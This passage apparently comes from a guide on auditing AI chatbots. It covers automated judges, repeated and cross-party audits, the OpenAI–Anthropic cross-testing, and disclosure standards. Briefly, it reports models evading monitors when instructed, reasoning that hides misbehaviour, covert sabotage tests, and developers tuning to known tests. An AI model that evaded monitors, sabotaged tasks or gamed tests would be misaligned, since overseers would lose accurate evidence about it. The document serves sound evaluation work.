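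The 20 missed failures are much harder to find. If people read 3,000 random unflagged conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among such conversations would be 0.1%. That rate would mean about 1,000 missed failures, ten times the total number of failures that occurred.

Using the same judge before and after release hides its errors. If it misses half of all false assurances both times, the forecast and observed rates can both be 16 per 100,000 when the true rate is 32. Williams and colleagues used the same judges both times, which makes the comparison fair, but agreement between the two rates doesn't show that either is right.

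Fewer flags can also mean that failures have become harder to detect. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of its misbehaviour, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to. Most of these results come from tests that asked for evasion, so they don't show that Astra hides anything in ordinary use. But a monitor that relies on a model's reasoning may miss more failures after an upgrade, which would lower the flagged rate even if the chatbot's behaviour stayed the same.

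When the insurer rejects a claim, it can also check whether the chatbot had told that customer they were covered, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on a judge reading transcripts. These cases arrive months late and include only customers who went on to claim, so the insurer can't use them to estimate the overall rate. It can use them to check whether the monitor flagged the conversations that cost customers money.

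## Repeating, reporting and reusing an audit

Suppose a second insurer is thinking of buying the same chatbot and would rather rely on the first insurer's audit than pay for its own. Whether it can depends partly on whether anyone has repeated the audit and partly on how much the auditor disclosed.

### Three ways to repeat an audit

A second team can rerun the auditor's instrument, build its own instrument for the same claim, or test the claim by a different method.

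| Check | Example | If the results agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same instrument | The team reruns the same briefs, probing model and judge | The result wasn't a slip or a lucky run, but the judge may still be wrong | The chatbot, the judge or an unreported setting may have changed |
| New instrument | The team writes its own briefs and rubric from the same definition | The finding doesn't depend on one team's choices, except any that both teams made | Either instrument may be at fault, or the teams read the definition differently |
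| Different method | The insurer compares rejected claims with what the chatbot told those customers | The problem isn't a product of simulated conversations | One method may miss the behaviour or measure something slightly different |

When two audit instruments give different results, the teams can score each other's transcripts to find out why. Suppose the first team reports a harmful rate of 20% and the second reports 8%. If the second team's judge flags 19% of the first team's transcripts, the difference comes mainly from the conversations, but if it flags only 9%, the difference comes mainly from the judges.

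Checks by another party are rare. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, covering capabilities as well as safety. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers often can't tell why, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

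### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies used their existing tools with few changes, and neither aimed for exact comparisons.

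One result held in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. OpenAI (2025) sent the models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly easier to fool than the other four models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used a Claude-based probing model to hold long simulated conversations and a Claude judge to score them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 again helped with misuse more readily than o3 did. The companies used different prompts, conversation lengths and judges, so a fault in one test is unlikely to explain the result. Their results for o4-mini agreed less, as it resisted OpenAI's attacks but Anthropic found it worse than o3 on many measures, including misuse.

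Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the forbidden questions. OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated judge. In one case, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people. The judge counted Sonnet 4's blunt refusal as resisting but marked Opus 4's answer as a failure, although it listed only lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant. The judge made such mistakes on every model, but more often on the Claude models.

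In a test of factual questions without web access, a buyer's choice of model would depend on whether they counted right or wrong answers. The two Claude models often declined to answer, so they gave fewer wrong answers than o3 but also fewer right ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for all three.

Anthropic's results also changed when it probed the models differently. In the long conversations, o3 often did as well as the Claude models or better. Anthropic then ran a different probing model 50 times on each target system. This model chose its own topics and mostly tried short, single-turn exchanges, and o3 had no advantage over the Claude models in this test. The judge had also changed from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

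The test software also caused problems. Anthropic had built its text-only scaffold for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, usually by saying they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it. Bowman and colleagues don't think this substantially affected the misuse results, but it complicated the tests that relied heavily on tools. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences in capability under a setup that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. If the test software causes a model to fail at sabotage, the model can look safer than it is.

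Testing every model the same way doesn't fully solve this. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate channel for standing instructions, and Claude models have no equivalent. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison on a tutoring test, where models had to avoid giving students the answer. With the developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75. Leaving it out makes the comparison more even, but a company that uses GPT-4.1 with a developer message would learn more from the score with it included.

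### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run a series of joint tests. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the network's third exercise, which moved on to AI agents. One strand tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two language models and human annotators as judges.

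In that strand, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, while the participants translated the tasks and checked the results in their own languages. The exercise therefore gives more evidence on whether findings hold across languages and human judges than on whether independent instruments agree. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. In the separate cybersecurity strand, three members ran the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

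Seah and colleagues measured how often the model judges disagreed with human annotators, but the annotators could see the models' verdicts while they worked, which may have made them agree more often. The comparison also counts only pass or fail, so a person and a model could fail an agent for different reasons and still count as agreeing. The developer of one of the two model judges claims support only for English.

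Institutes in Singapore and South Korea tried a more independent design in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They gave three agents 12 ordinary office and customer service tasks, such as handling refunds, to see whether the agents mishandled sensitive data. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the tests, then built separate test environments to find out whether the choice of environment affected the findings. In South Korea's version, for example, the agent had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the software alternated between agent and user. An agent that rarely asks questions might therefore receive less guidance in the Korean version.

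None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. This result is easy to reproduce because each agent has to make only one mistake in 12 tasks. Comparing the agents' safety rates or rankings would be a stricter test of whether the two environments agree.

Under the institutes' scoring rule, a small difference in setup could also change a rate. If an agent never sends an email, a judge can't tell whether the email would have contained a password. Baek and colleagues mark such criteria "not applicable" and leave them out of the safety rate. Suppose an agent faces ten safety criteria, gets stuck before reaching six and satisfies the other four. Its safety rate is 100%. If it reaches all ten in another environment and satisfies seven, its rate falls to 70%. The institutes therefore also track how often criteria don't apply, and another team would need that figure to compare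 its own results.

### What a report has to disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an audit. It covers who the auditors are, how the developer chose and paid them, what access and resources they had, what they tested and how, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should give their reasons, assumptions and limitations for each item. They should also say what would make the audit obsolete and when they will repeat it.

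Staufer and colleagues scored 20 published reports on frontier AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report can still get full marks for the item on outside review by disclosing that there was none.

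Software assembles Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues proposed in 2026, from existing records of models, benchmarks and test runs, so auditors don't fill them in by hand. The cards flag missing settings and incomplete documentation, show whether the developer or an outsider reported a score, and point out differences between reported results. They also list the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind each score, which helps readers spot when two scores with the same name measure different things. But the software can only collect published information, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the framework looks for.

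An executable specification of the kind that ASSERT runs from would help another team to repeat the test. It wouldn't by itself show whether the judge agreed with people or who paid for the audit, so a report needs both the specification and the context. The insurer's auditor could fit the essentials into one table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Judge flagged 96 of 400 test conversations (24%, 95% interval 20–28%) |
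| Behaviour | Customer led to believe the policy covers something it excludes or leaves open |
| System | Dated model version, insurer's system prompt, policy search on, filter on, English |
| Test cases | 400 briefs, five topics by four kinds of pressure, not weighted to real use |
| Conversations | Named probing model, up to six turns, one attempt per brief |
| Judge | Named version and full prompt; flags only what the transcript plainly shows; any of ten criteria counts |
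| Human check | 200 transcripts; judge catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 12% of harmless ones; corrected rate about 15% |
| Sensitivity | Three reruns gave 23–25%; a second company's judge gave 17% |
| Access and payment | Auditor saw replies and tool calls; insurer paid; no ties to the supplier |
| Not tested | Spanish; customers already in hospital abroad |
| Valid until | Any change to the model, prompt, search, filter or policy wording, or 12 months |

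She should attach the briefs, transcripts and individual labels where customers' privacy and security allow. The second insurer could then apply its own judge or pick out the topics it cares about. It couldn't adopt the 24% figure, because its policy document and system prompt are different. But it could reuse the definition, most of the briefs and perhaps the rubric, which would save much of the work.

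### New York's hiring audits

An audit can satisfy New York City's Local Law 144 and still reveal little about a system in use. Since July 2023, employers using certain automated hiring and promotion tools have needed a bias audit from the past year and have had to publish a summary of it. The auditor calculates each group's "impact ratio" by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

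Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 audits from 44 reports published up to early November 2024 in *Auditing the Audits*. Three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers often couldn't tell how much it had contributed. Test data was used in 16% of reports. Some of these audits scored imaginary applicants with a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair.

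The required metric also may not reflect how employers use the tool. When a tool gives applicants a score, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cutoffs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 13 men and seven women, the ratio is 0.54.

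In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible selection rates for a group if all the applicants with missing data belonged to it:

selected / (applied + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applied + missing).

If 50 more people of unknown sex had applied in the earlier example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150. Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. Using bounds like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the figure would be 28%.

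The audits were also hard to compare over time. Many didn't give the tool's version, so a change between 2023 and 2024 could reflect a new tool or just new data. Some employers or auditors posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue contained identical figures, probably from shared analyses. Treating these reports as independent confirmations would count the same evidence several times.

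### Deciding when to repeat an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They recommend automated monitoring for fast-changing parts of a system, a review after a major release or serious incident, and periodic in-depth audits for slower-changing matters such as governance.

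The insurer and its auditor could agree on triggers before the chatbot goes into service:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New underlying model, or further training | Full audit, including human checks of the judge |
| New system prompt, tool, scaffold or filter | The same briefs on the old and new configurations; a full audit if they aren't equivalent |
| New policy wording | Briefs about the changed clauses, plus a sample of the others |
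| New language or type of customer | New briefs and human labels for that group, then a new estimate for real use |
| New definition of harm | Labels on stored transcripts, with people checking that the judge follows the definition |
| New judge | Labels on stored transcripts |
| More complaints or monitor flags | A check of the flagged conversations, then targeted tests |

These triggers suit an insurer that relied on a rate from the audit. If the insurer relied on a ranking, an update to a competitor's chatbot is also a trigger. If it relied on a pass with a wide margin, it can tolerate larger changes before repeating the whole audit.

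Small changes can add up. Suppose the supplier updates the chatbot five times, and each update raises the harmful rate by two points. Each version could pass a test that it is within five points of the previous one, even though the total increase is ten points. The auditor should therefore compare each version with the one she fully audited.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows some reuse. For a given systemic risk, a developer does not need independent external evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference between the models that could be expected to raise the risk. This approach makes sense for a danger that depends on capability, such as help building a weapon. It would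 work less well for false assurance, because a less capable chatbot might mislead customers more often.

Illinois SB 315 instead requires annual audits from 2028. A fixed schedule ensures an audit takes place even when the developer reports no important changes, but a model may change several times between audits. The New York audits also suggest that a yearly deadline is of limited use if the new audit relies on old data, since some of the 2024 reports appeared to cover the same period as those from 2023.

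### Replacing a retired judge

Companies retire commercial models, so an auditor who repeats her audit every year will eventually lose the model she uses as a judge. Suppose judge A flagged 20% of 400 transcripts last year. The supplier has since updated the chatbot, judge A is no longer available, and judge B flags 15% of 400 new transcripts. To compare the two years, the auditor has judge B relabel last year's transcripts, and it flags 14% of them. Measured by the same judge, the rate has risen by one point, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The audit therefore provides no evidence of an improvement, despite the five-point drop between judge A's figure and judge B's.

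To make this possible, she has to store the complete transcripts, including tool calls, along with the rubric and the policy document that applied at the time. She should also keep the human labels and use them to check judge B before she relies on it. Because a judge's errors can differ between versions of a chatbot, people also need to label some of the new transcripts. If she knows judge A will soon be unavailable, she can run both judges on a sample of new transcripts. An open-weight judge avoids much of the problem because she can keep her own copy.

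The insurer may also have to reconsider its 25% limit if it chose that figure with judge A's strictness in mind.

### Standard and varied instruments

Sharing a test among auditors makes audits cheaper and easier to compare. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out that auditors typically do the laborious work of an audit once and then discard it. The team scaled up an earlier audit of software that picks out names in text, so that others could use it to test similar products. They kept the test data hidden and published only aggregate findings, because developers who can see a test can tune their products to pass it.

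Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the prompts to show that some of the "harmful" ones were harmless. An accredited reviewer could inspect a hidden test on everyone's behalf, but buyers would then have to trust the reviewer.

Even a secret test can have blind spots. If every insurer used the same judge, all their audits would share its mistakes. A test can also reflect the system it was designed for. OpenAI built one of its tests from prompts that people had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, and replayed them on Claude. The Claude models did well, but they may have had weaknesses that those prompts did not expose. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore all the useful ways to design such tests.

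An auditor can combine the two approaches by keeping some test cases and replacing others. Suppose she reuses 300 of the insurer's briefs each year and adds 100 new ones. After an update, the chatbot's harmful rate falls from 20% to 8% on the old briefs but is 19% on the new ones. The supplier may have tuned the chatbot to the old briefs, or the new ones may be harder. If the previous version of the chatbot is still available, she can run the new briefs on it. If its harmful rate on them is also about 20%, the new briefs are no harder than the old ones, and the improvement doesn't extend to briefs the supplier hasn't seen.
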